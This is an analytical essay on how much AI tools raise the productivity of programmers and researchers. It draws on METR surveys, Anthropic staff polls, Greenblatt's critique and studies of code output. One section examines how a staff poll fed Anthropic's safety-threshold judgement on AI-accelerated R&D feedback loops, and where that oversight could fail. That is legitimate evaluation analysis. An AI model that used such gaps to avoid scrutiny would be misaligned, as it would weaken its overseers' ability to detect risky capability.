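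The opinion itself can still be wrong. A columnist who co-writes the Financial Times newsletter tried two of the questions on himself. He guessed that last month's work would have taken him an extra week without AI, and that he could still deliver about 80% of the value if he lost it. Both answers imply an uplift of 1.25×, and he was pleased that they matched. But he also thought that two of the five extra days went on additions that readers might not have missed. Excluding those two days, a 20-day month's work would have taken 23 days without AI, an uplift of only 1.15×. By his own account, both answers may therefore have been too high, even though they matched.

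All three value questions require people to imagine their work without AI. If they imagine it as slower than it would really be, all three answers will be too high. METR adds that respondents could guess why it was asking similar questions and make their answers match.

Some differences between groups also look sensible. People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains, and people who spent less of their time coding reported smaller ones. We would expect this pattern if the reports reflect real benefits, but also if enthusiasts both use AI more and exaggerate more.

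### The points system

To find unreliable respondents, METR gave points for suspicious answers and removed anyone with more than five, which reduced the sample from 359 to 349. The heaviest penalty was six points, enough for removal, and it applied to people who contradicted themselves about whether AI helps by giving one answer below 0.6× and another above 1.67×.

METR was lenient about most other contradictions. Suppose a respondent said that last month's work would have taken her two months without AI, that she could still deliver half of its value, and that her team would need twenty copies of her. Twenty is ten times what her other two answers imply, but she would receive only four points for this contradiction and stay in the sample.

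Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common problem was that even their lowest estimates for each activity added up to at least 150% of their working time. Some people may have counted the same hours under two activities. Still, if many respondents could not divide up their actual working time, it is hard to trust their estimates of an imaginary month without AI.

The system also penalised people who thought AI was becoming less useful. Someone who reported 4× for 2025, 2× for 2026 and 1× for 2027 would receive six points, even if they sincerely believed this. Only ten people were removed, so the effect on the published medians is probably small, and METR found that most of its main results did not depend on where it set the limit. Two exceptions were the median for speed and the forecast for 2027. The forecast rose somewhat under very strict filters, possibly because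 those filters remove more of the people who expect a decline.

### Claims of 10× or more

METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave answers of at least 10× to two or more of the value questions.

| Respondents | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | Their public work showed that they had overstated the gain |
| 2 | Their descriptions did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do |
| 1 | Agents did an impressive amount of work, but probably increased its quantity more than its value |
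| 2 | There was too little information to judge |

METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. Some valuable work is private and METR could not see it, so it limited its firmest conclusion to the two people whose work was public. It also warned that reviewers' own biases could easily affect a review of this kind.

The review gives good reason to doubt claims of 10×, but much less reason to doubt the median. The seven people are 2% of the sample, and replacing all their answers with 1× would barely change the median. The highest answers in a survey are also more likely than others to contain large errors. METR is more tentative in doubting the rest of the sample. It considers averages as high as 2× plausible, but thinks people may be giving higher answers than they would after thinking about the question for longer.

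### What people would give up to keep AI

If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. METR also asked about this, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month.

We can work out what this would imply for a self-employed worker whose income is equal to the value of what she produces. If her uplift is U, losing AI would cost her a share of her income equal to:

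share lost = 1 − 1/U

An uplift of 2× gives 50%, and an uplift of 1.4× gives 29%. The median sacrifice therefore matches METR's lowest value estimate almost exactly, but this is probably a coincidence. Most respondents work for employers, who receive much of the extra value, so respondents should be willing to pay less than the formula implies. They might also pay for something other than output, such as not having to write tedious code by hand.

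METR considers the evidence weak. It did not know what respondents earned, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate their base pay from their employer and location, and checked only some of the estimates. The answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated salary. METR wishes it had asked what employers would pay, and how much respondents value other tools such as the internet or their calendar.

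Respondents who offer a third of their salary to keep AI may also be overstating its value to them, because the choice is hypothetical. METR suggests making it real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. In METR's late-2025 experiment, some developers turned down work at $50 an hour because they might have had to do it without AI, which is evidence that they sincerely valued the tools.

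But even a real payment would only show what people believe AI is worth to them. The programmers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster and might well have paid to keep it. A month without AI would be more informative if METR also recorded how much work people finished during that month.

### Why METR's own staff reported the least

METR suggests four explanations for its staff's low answers, and each would leave different evidence.

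| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff know about the perception gap and correct their estimates towards the truth | Their reports match their measured uplift, while other people's reports are too high |
| Staff know about the perception gap and correct too far | Their reports are below their measured uplift |
| Staff do different kinds of work | The difference disappears among people who do similar work |
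| Staff are less able to switch to tasks where AI adds the most value | AI has changed their choice of tasks less than other people's |

METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff are correcting their estimates in the right direction. It admits that this is mostly intuition.

A simple experiment could test whether knowing about the perception gap lowers people's answers. METR could describe its 2025 trial to a random half of the outside respondents before asking them about their uplift. If that half's answers fell to the level of METR's staff, there would be little need to attribute the difference between staff and outsiders to the kind of work they do. To find out whether the lower answers were more accurate, METR would also have to measure the uplift.

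METR has since tried a method that could help. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

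Everyone in that pilot had the same task and could not switch to another, so neither the kind of work nor the freedom to switch could affect the comparison. But the pilot compared two models, whereas the survey asked about having AI or not having it. If METR added a group without AI, recruited both its own staff and outsiders, and asked everyone how much AI had helped, it could see whether staff or outsiders gave estimates closer to the measured effect.

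A February note (METR, 2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven of METR's technical staff in January. The estimates ranged from about 1.5× to 13× on tasks done with the agent. At least some of the staff therefore seem to do work that AI can speed up a lot, which is slight evidence against the idea that their work is simply unsuitable for AI. The estimates can't show that staff underestimate their uplift, because they exclude work done without the agent. The note describes them as a soft upper bound and suggests that the true gains were substantially lower.

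Response rates could also explain part of the difference. METR's staff were far more likely to answer than the strangers it emailed. If the strangers who gained most from AI were the most likely to reply, those who replied would report more uplift than METR's staff even if everyone judged their own uplift correctly.

### METR's advice, and whether managers know better

METR mainly advises companies that run such surveys to define what they want to measure and to ask about value rather than speed. This seems right for a company that wants to know how much AI adds to its research. But value is a clearer measure than speed only if people agree on what is valuable. The Financial Times newsletter asks who should decide that, and suggests consulting customers as well as managers.

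METR also wants to survey the same people again. In March 2027 it could compare the uplift they report then with the 2.5× they predicted. It could also ask them to recall March 2026. If the median respondent remembered 1.5× instead of the 2× reported at the time, the recalled 1.3× for March 2025 would look doubtful too, because people might be understating past gains to fit their idea of progress. Both checks would still compare one self-report with another. METR also recommends a shorter questionnaire, since many respondents complained of fatigue.

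Its other major recommendation is to ask managers or productivity researchers how much AI has increased the value of employees' work, because they might judge it better. The survey included 48 founders and managers, but their answers can't be used to test this because METR asked them about their own work, not their employees'.

A manager has some advantages in judging how useful AI is. She sees what several people finish, can compare it with the same team's output a year earlier, and is less likely to value a dashboard that nobody needed. But she rarely knows how many hours each task took, and she may learn how much AI helps mainly by asking her staff, in which case she will repeat their errors. She may also have approved the spending on AI and want it to look worthwhile. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* warns, from personal experience, that the people who choose an organisation's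 tools are not always trying to raise productivity.

Executives surveyed elsewhere report much smaller gains than METR's respondents. Klement's *High hopes* describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. On average they thought AI had raised their company's productivity by 0.3% over three years. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* reports that more than 80% noticed no effect on productivity or employment.

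These executives were judging whole companies, many of which barely used AI, so their answers are consistent with a median of 2× among programmers and researchers. A separate survey of American employees, which Klement also describes, is a more useful comparison.

| | Gain over the past three years | Expected gain over the next three |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Employees in the United States | 0.5% | 0.9% |

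The executives reported smaller past gains than the employees but expected larger future ones, so caution alone does not explain the difference. Neither survey can show which group was right.

Expertise alone does not seem to be enough either. The economists and machine-learning researchers who predicted the result of METR's 2025 trial were further from the truth than the programmers. They were outsiders, though, whereas a company's own productivity researchers can consult its records. METR worked with two such researchers when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote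 that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Asking managers and productivity researchers is therefore useful mainly when they have seen evidence that employees have not, such as records of what a team delivered before and after it adopted AI. METR could test whether managers' estimates are more accurate than programmers' by running another randomised trial inside a company. Before anyone saw the results, it would ask the programmers and their managers separately how much AI had helped, and compare both answers with the measured effect.

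## Staff polls inside AI companies

Anthropic has published at least four polls on how much its models help its employees. METR describes its own survey as larger and more detailed than the ones Anthropic has used, but METR could not reach Anthropic's employees, who work at one of the leading AI companies and use new models before the public does.

| Date | Model | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
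| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 | Productivity gain now and a year earlier | Average gain of 50% now (1.5×) and 20% a year earlier (1.2×) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, all heavy users | Productivity gain | Median 2×, mean above 3× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Productivity gain from using the model | Gains of 30% to 700% (1.3× to 8×), median 100% (2×), mean 152% (2.52×) |
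| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 | Productivity uplift compared with no AI | Geometric mean of about 4× |

### Who answered, and how Anthropic averaged the answers

The August 2025 survey is the best documented of the four. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) includes the questions and describes how the company found respondents. Anthropic posted the survey in several Slack channels, which drew 68 responses, and wrote directly to 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 64 replied. Respondents estimated the 20% gain for a year earlier from memory in the same survey, and Anthropic warns that their memories may be distorted. The answers were not anonymous, so employees may also have exaggerated how much the company's own product helped them.

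Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of that Claude-assisted work, which comes to about 16% of all their work. This additional work included useful but tedious tasks, such as writing tests and documentation, and nice-to-have projects, such as interactive dashboards. For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. The 50% gain therefore seems to be mainly extra output, and its value depends on what that output was worth.

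Anthropic argued that METR's 2025 result might not apply to its staff, because they tended not to give Claude the kind of work where AI had slowed METR's programmers down. This is a good reason to expect that Claude helped them, but a weaker reason to trust the 50% figure, because people can choose the right tasks for an AI and still misjudge how much time it saves.

The result for Opus 4.5 may be higher because Anthropic polled more enthusiastic users. In August, 14% of the 132 respondents, or about 18 people, said Claude more than doubled their productivity. Anthropic asked roughly the same number of people about Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had polled only those 18 in August, it would have reported a median above 2× for the older models too.

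In a small sample, a single extreme answer can also change the average substantially. Anthropic polled 16 people about Opus 4.6, and at least one reported a gain of 700%. Leaving out one such answer would reduce the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. The median, 2×, is much less sensitive to a single extreme answer, so it summarizes this poll better than the mean, 2.52×.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a geometric mean, which also limits the influence of very high answers. If one person reports 2× and another reports 8×, the ordinary mean is 5× but the geometric mean is 4×. The answers about Mythos Preview varied widely, so their ordinary mean must have been higher. Comparing their geometric mean of 4× with the ordinary mean of 2.52× for Opus 4.6 therefore understates the difference between the two polls.

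### How the 4× figure entered a safety decision

A model crosses the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if it can replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI itself counts, not acceleration from hiring people and buying computers, because the threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

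When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had some reason to suspect such an acceleration. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and those scores had begun to rise faster. They were improving at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which previous model Anthropic treated as the turning point. The estimate is rough, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. But part of the range is above the doubling in the policy, so Anthropic had to ask whether AI was the cause.

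It concluded that AI had not caused the faster improvement. This was partly because researchers said they had made the main advances without much help from AI, and partly because Anthropic looked into early claims about the model's contributions and found them overstated. It also argued that the improvement reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any contribution from AI would have come from older models.

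In the Redwood Research post on the staff poll, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks this last argument supports the opposite conclusion. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up even more. He considers this a minor or moderate problem with the assessment, and Anthropic did say it would keep watching the trend. His reply seems right, since the policy is meant to catch a feedback loop early and a large effect from older models would be a sign of one.

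In its assessment, Anthropic considered the staff poll as a possible objection to its estimate that AI had less than doubled the pace of overall progress, since employees had reported being four times as productive. Anthropic replied that faster staff do not produce equally faster progress, because promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one employees reported.

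Exaggerated answers do not weaken this argument. If 4× is too little to double progress, then a true uplift of 2× is also too little. The argument fails only if employees underestimated their uplift or if Anthropic was wrong about how uplift turns into progress. The second is more worrying because Anthropic gave only the result of its calculation.

We can partly infer what Anthropic assumed. If overall progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, and doubling progress requires an uplift of 40×, then the power is about 0.19. An uplift of 4× would therefore speed up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3×. Anthropic may have used a more complicated formula, but its two published statements fit a multiplier of about this size.

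The assessment of Mythos Preview also influenced later releases. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Comparing each model with a stronger one avoids repeating the whole assessment, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

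### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also asked 18 people about the other test in its policy, whether AI can do researchers' jobs. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level with three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its tasks. Anthropic considered these answers consistent with its view that the model was not a replacement for junior staff and would not double the pace of progress.

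The company suspected that even these numbers were too high. After the previous release, it had discussed the question with respondents, and fewer of them thought the model qualified afterwards. It did not repeat these discussions for Mythos Preview, but expected they would have had the same effect.

Such a conversation can be useful, because "replace an entry-level researcher" is nearly as vague as "productivity uplift". One person may be thinking of a week of well-defined coding and another of a year in the job, including meetings. But the company should question everyone. If it asks only the people who said yes to reconsider, the number of yes answers can only fall, even if just as many people said no by mistake. It would also help if someone outside the company led the conversation, since an employee may find it hard to insist on an answer that could trigger stricter safeguards for a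 new product.

Counting votes is also an odd way to settle the question. The one person who said yes might have misunderstood the question, or might work in the area where Mythos Preview is strongest and have seen something the other 17 had not. To find out which, Anthropic could give the model a month of work from that person's junior colleagues and see how much it finished.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a longer survey about what Mythos Preview could do. Respondents were much more likely to say that the model would probably reach a given level within three months than that it already had. They leaned towards expecting it to manage a well-defined week-long task, but were almost evenly split on an ambiguous one. Most did not expect it to replace an entry-level researcher. Such forecasts have an advantage over estimates of uplift because Anthropic can check after three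 months whether they came true.

### Greenblatt's objections to the 4× figure

Greenblatt's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4× figure measured, because the company had not given the wording of the question or the time people spent on it. He was also unsure whether Anthropic believed the figure. The company had written that it took the result seriously and found it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". That could mean it thought 4× was about right, or only that it agreed the model was very helpful.

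One natural reading is a serial labor acceleration of 4×, meaning that technical staff who lost access to AI would have to work four times as fast to compensate. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. He guessed about 1.55× overall for Mythos Preview and 1.75× for research engineering alone, compared with about 1.3× for Opus 4.5.

He calls these guesses imprecise and has little confidence in them. He bases them partly on using the models and talking to people at Anthropic, and his impression is that well-informed employees put the figure closer to 1.5× than to 4×. This is second-hand evidence from people he chose to talk to, so it cannot show that the poll was wrong, but it suggests that employees would give lower figures if they thought carefully about serial labor acceleration.

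The perception gap alone probably does not explain the difference between 4× and 1.55×. In METR's first trial, programmers' estimates were about 1.5 times the measured uplift. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 2.7×, still far above Greenblatt's guess. The question could easily explain the rest, because an employee who thinks about how long last week's work would have taken by hand can truthfully answer 4× even if serial labor acceleration is much lower.

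If Greenblatt came to believe that the true serial labor acceleration was 4×, his median estimate for when AI will automate coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his estimate for when it will match humans at AI research would fall from five years to about 2.5. Most of this change would come from concluding that existing models were already much closer to full automation than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

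He therefore asks Anthropic to publish the question and say how much effort went into the poll. If the company thinks the poll mostly captures a general impression, he thinks it should say so or leave the poll out of future system cards. He would also like to know what named leaders, such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, believe and why. Ideally, he writes, a third party would interview staff and managers at several AI companies in the same way.

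Greenblatt cares more about polling people who understand the different measures of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting than about polling a representative sample. These people would be less likely to misread the question. But they may talk to one another and share expectations about AI, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. A company could reduce both problems by choosing employees at random and explaining the measures to them before asking for a number.

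### From faster staff to faster AI progress

Greenblatt also disputes how much uplift it would take to double AI progress. He starts with a simple case. If employees worked X times faster and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, he assumes that research on AI methods would go X times faster. To work out what happens when only the employees speed up, he uses the formula:

research speed = serial labor acceleration^0.55 × computing power^0.45

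The exponents add up to one, so the formula gives X when both quantities grow by X. If staff work four times faster with the same computing power, research speeds up by:

4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.14×

In his estimate this research drives only about two thirds of AI progress, and faster staff leave the rest unchanged:

overall progress = (2/3 × 2.14) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.76×

He rounds the two results to 2.15× and 1.75×. We can run the same steps backwards to find the uplift that would double progress. Overall progress reaches 2× when research speeds up by 2.5×, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. For research to speed up that much, staff would have to work 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3, times as fast.

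The table applies his formula with this exponent for labor and with the two others he finds somewhat plausible.

| Serial labor acceleration | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (his guess for Opus 4.5) | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.13× |
| 1.55× (his guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| 4× (the staff poll) | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
| Needed to double progress | 21× | 5.3× | 3.7× |

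If the 4× in the staff poll were serial labor acceleration, Mythos Preview would come close to Anthropic's threshold with the middle exponent and cross it with the highest. With Greenblatt's guess of 1.55×, it stays far below the threshold with every exponent. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore easiest to defend if its employees' answers were much too high or measured something else, but the company wrote that it took those answers seriously.

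Anthropic claims that doubling progress would take about 40×, but the exponents all imply much lower figures. Greenblatt believes the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8×. He suspects that Anthropic relies on a private model that gives less cautious conclusions than the public ones, and he asks the company to publish that model or let outsiders review it.

Part of the disagreement may be about how long the speedup has to last. Greenblatt calculates the immediate change in pace and sets aside diminishing returns, the tendency for advances to get harder as researchers find the easy ones. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns when it explains why doubling productivity would not double progress. If Anthropic was estimating progress over a year or more, it would need a larger uplift than Greenblatt does. Computing power could also limit progress more than his formula assumes. He expects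 the formula to work reasonably well for increases below about 30×, so it may not apply to an uplift of 40×.

Another possibility, which Greenblatt raises, is that Anthropic meant 40× on its own poll, not 40× serial labor acceleration. Suppose he is right in guessing that employees report 4× when the true uplift is only 1.55×. If the reported and true gains above 1× stay in the same proportion, employees will report about 24× when the true uplift reaches 5.3×, which is much closer to Anthropic's 40×. A company that reads its poll this way should say so, because outsiders will otherwise take 4× literally.

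### Anthropic's clarification and the sceptics

Anthropic gave more details about the productivity poll in the Opus 4.7 system card, including that it ran the poll over Slack and that about 130 people answered. Greenblatt welcomed these details in a note on the forum copy of his post. With that many responses, it is unlikely that a handful of enthusiasts produced the 4× figure, especially since Anthropic used a geometric mean. But people answering a poll in a chat channel probably don't take much time to imagine months of work without AI, and those who like the model may be more inclined to answer.

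One reader of the post doubted that any survey would satisfy Greenblatt, asking why he would believe employees' reports of 4× uplift months later if he did not believe them now. The challenge is fair, because someone who rejects every high answer as exaggerated learns nothing from surveys. Greenblatt replied that he also had other evidence, such as conversations with employees and his own use of the models. He had already said how much a credible figure of 4× would change his forecasts. He also thought some people at Anthropic would expect slower progress if the uplift turned out to be much lower than they believed.

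The same reader thought Greenblatt might be counting the gains twice, because the poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, while forecasts already account for the help from earlier models. Greenblatt answered that a high uplift would mainly change his view of how capable current models are. The objection is stronger against anyone who multiplies the present pace of progress by 1.75. Greenblatt estimates that progress was about 1.10 times as fast with Opus 4.5 as without AI, and about 1.18 times as fast with Mythos Preview, so the newer model increased the pace by only about 7%.

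Other readers doubted that publishing more would help. One thought that people who believe the hype would read only the headline, while sceptics would assume the worst whatever the details. Another suspected that convincing evidence of a 4× speedup would reveal more about Anthropic's internal work than the company would accept. Greenblatt's proposal for outside interviewers would partly address the second worry, because they could examine confidential projects and publish only their estimates.

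A careful poll would be more persuasive if it found small gains, because employees of an AI company have several reasons to report large ones. If Anthropic explained serial labor acceleration to a random sample of its staff and they still answered 4×, sceptics could reasonably ask for other evidence. If the answers fell to about 1.5×, it would be hard to argue that the original 4× had measured serial labor acceleration.

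## Records of work as a check on self-reports

An alternative to asking employees is to look at what they produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

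Anthropic compares this figure with its March poll, in which the median respondent estimated producing about 4× as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". That wording partly addresses Greenblatt's complaint that outsiders could not tell what the poll measured, and should exclude Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat below 4×. It also says 8× almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

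### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's overall output. He concluded that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers a serial uplift of more than 2×, with a central estimate of about 2.5×. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

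His simplest model divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding. If their code output rises by a factor M and their other output stays the same, then:

uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83×. Kwa chose 0.5 for β because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so this part of the calculation is also based on impressions. He says a more thorough analysis should vary β. Lowering it to one third gives an uplift of 2×, and lowering it to one quarter gives 1.68×.

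Kwa did vary the elasticity of substitution, a number that is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup that would produce 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

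If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Coding must then become 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and this frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a speedup of 4.8× is enough. The differences in speedup and in time spent coding almost cancel, so the uplift barely changes. They do so because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the value of M at which small changes in the elasticity around 1 have no effect on the uplift. The elasticity would matter more if the increase in code were much smaller or larger than eightfold.

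The result depends far more on assuming that a line of code written now is worth as much as one written before AI. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in useful code, Kwa's simplest formula gives exactly 2×.

Kwa tries to correct for this. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers his estimate to between 2.33× and 2.66×. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers had completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use it. Kwa combines a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, with the first correction, and his estimate falls to between 1.84× and 2.08×. Most of that range is below the 2× in his conclusion.

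He still doubts that longer code explains much of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and later rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times. Newer models do not seem to him much wordier than older ones. But he concedes that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it become more bloated.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a colleague who decided to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may also write more code simply because coding has become more fun.

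Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, commented on a draft that a twofold uplift was plausible but that Kwa had updated too much on one metric. Rush wrote that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5× and the argument fails. Kwa's simplest formula converts 2.5× to an uplift of 1.58×, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55×. The same record can therefore support either estimate, depending on how much of the new code is useful.

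The record of code output is harder to reconcile with the 4× in the staff poll. Even if every line counts in full, eight times the code raises total output only 2.83×. To reach 4×, AI would also have to double researchers' output in everything other than coding. The poll took place in March, and code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, so the rest of their work would have had to reach about 2.8 times its old level. AI does help with other work, but a gain that large seems unlikely. The record therefore supports the employees' belief that AI helps them a lot, but suggests that 4× is too high for their total output.

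### A company that set out to double its output

Anthropic's figure compares its engineers with their own past, so it also reflects everything else that changed at the company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data that allowed a better comparison, from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI and when.

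The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after she started using it, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if her output rises by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by a factor of 1.1, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or 1.36×. The comparison included 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

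Their main estimate from this comparison is 1.46×. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The initial rise is better established than the later gain, because developers who write more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use could be partly a result of high output. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they acknowledge that the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

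The company was also unusually well suited to AI, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits the slowdown METR found among programmers working on large, mature projects.

People who must double a number may find ways to do so without doing more work. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not split their work into smaller pieces. New features per developer rose by a factor of 2.1 and bug fixes by a factor of 2.6, although some fixes may have repaired mistakes in AI-written code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

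But human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests. The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If human review was useful, part of the measured gain came from doing less of it.

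### How the gain shrinks before release

A pull request is still an intermediate step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI from lines of code to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never adopted it and had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, so the matched developer had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. The researchers also applied the method to two tools without AI. Activity jumped after developers adopted these too, but most of the increase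 soon faded. The gains from AI lasted at least 30 weeks.

The table shows each kind of output relative to the level the researchers would expect without the tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for others to use. The last column adds the effects of autocomplete, agents that developers supervise, and agents that work on their own.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three kinds of tool |
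|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.28× | 8.41× | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.51× | 2.87× | 3.9× |
| Commits | 1.36× | 2.09× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.11× | 1.66× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.14× | 1.26× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.10× | 1.20× | 1.3× |

Supervised agents increased the GitHub developers' lines of code about eightfold, roughly the same increase as among Anthropic's engineers, but pull requests rose by only 66% and releases by 20%. The GitHub developers and Anthropic's researchers do different work, so we can't apply these ratios directly to Anthropic. Still, they show that a large increase in code can accompany a small increase in finished products, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption behind Kwa's estimate.

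Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to bottlenecks. Someone has to check the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready, and AI speeds up these steps less than it speeds up writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is of little use without extra effort to review and integrate it.

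The percentages describe the average developer's gain, which can be much larger than the gain in total output. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%. The difference matters here because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

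Some of the shrinkage may come from limits on what the researchers could count. Their estimate for releases covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adopting AI, which excludes most of the sample. Releases also vary in size. If a team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many features into each one, a count of releases would not show the improvement.

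Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at how much people used new software. The number of new applications rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, rose less on Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These figures have no comparison group, and they leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. Even so, they give little support to the idea that a large rise in coding has produced a similar rise in value to users.

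### Letting a model guess the time without AI

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude saves 80% of the time on a task.

A transcript is a better record of a conversation than the user's memory of it, but it contains no more information about what would have happened without AI. Claude has to estimate that, just as a survey respondent does. It also has less information than the respondent about how skilled she is and what she did after closing the chat.

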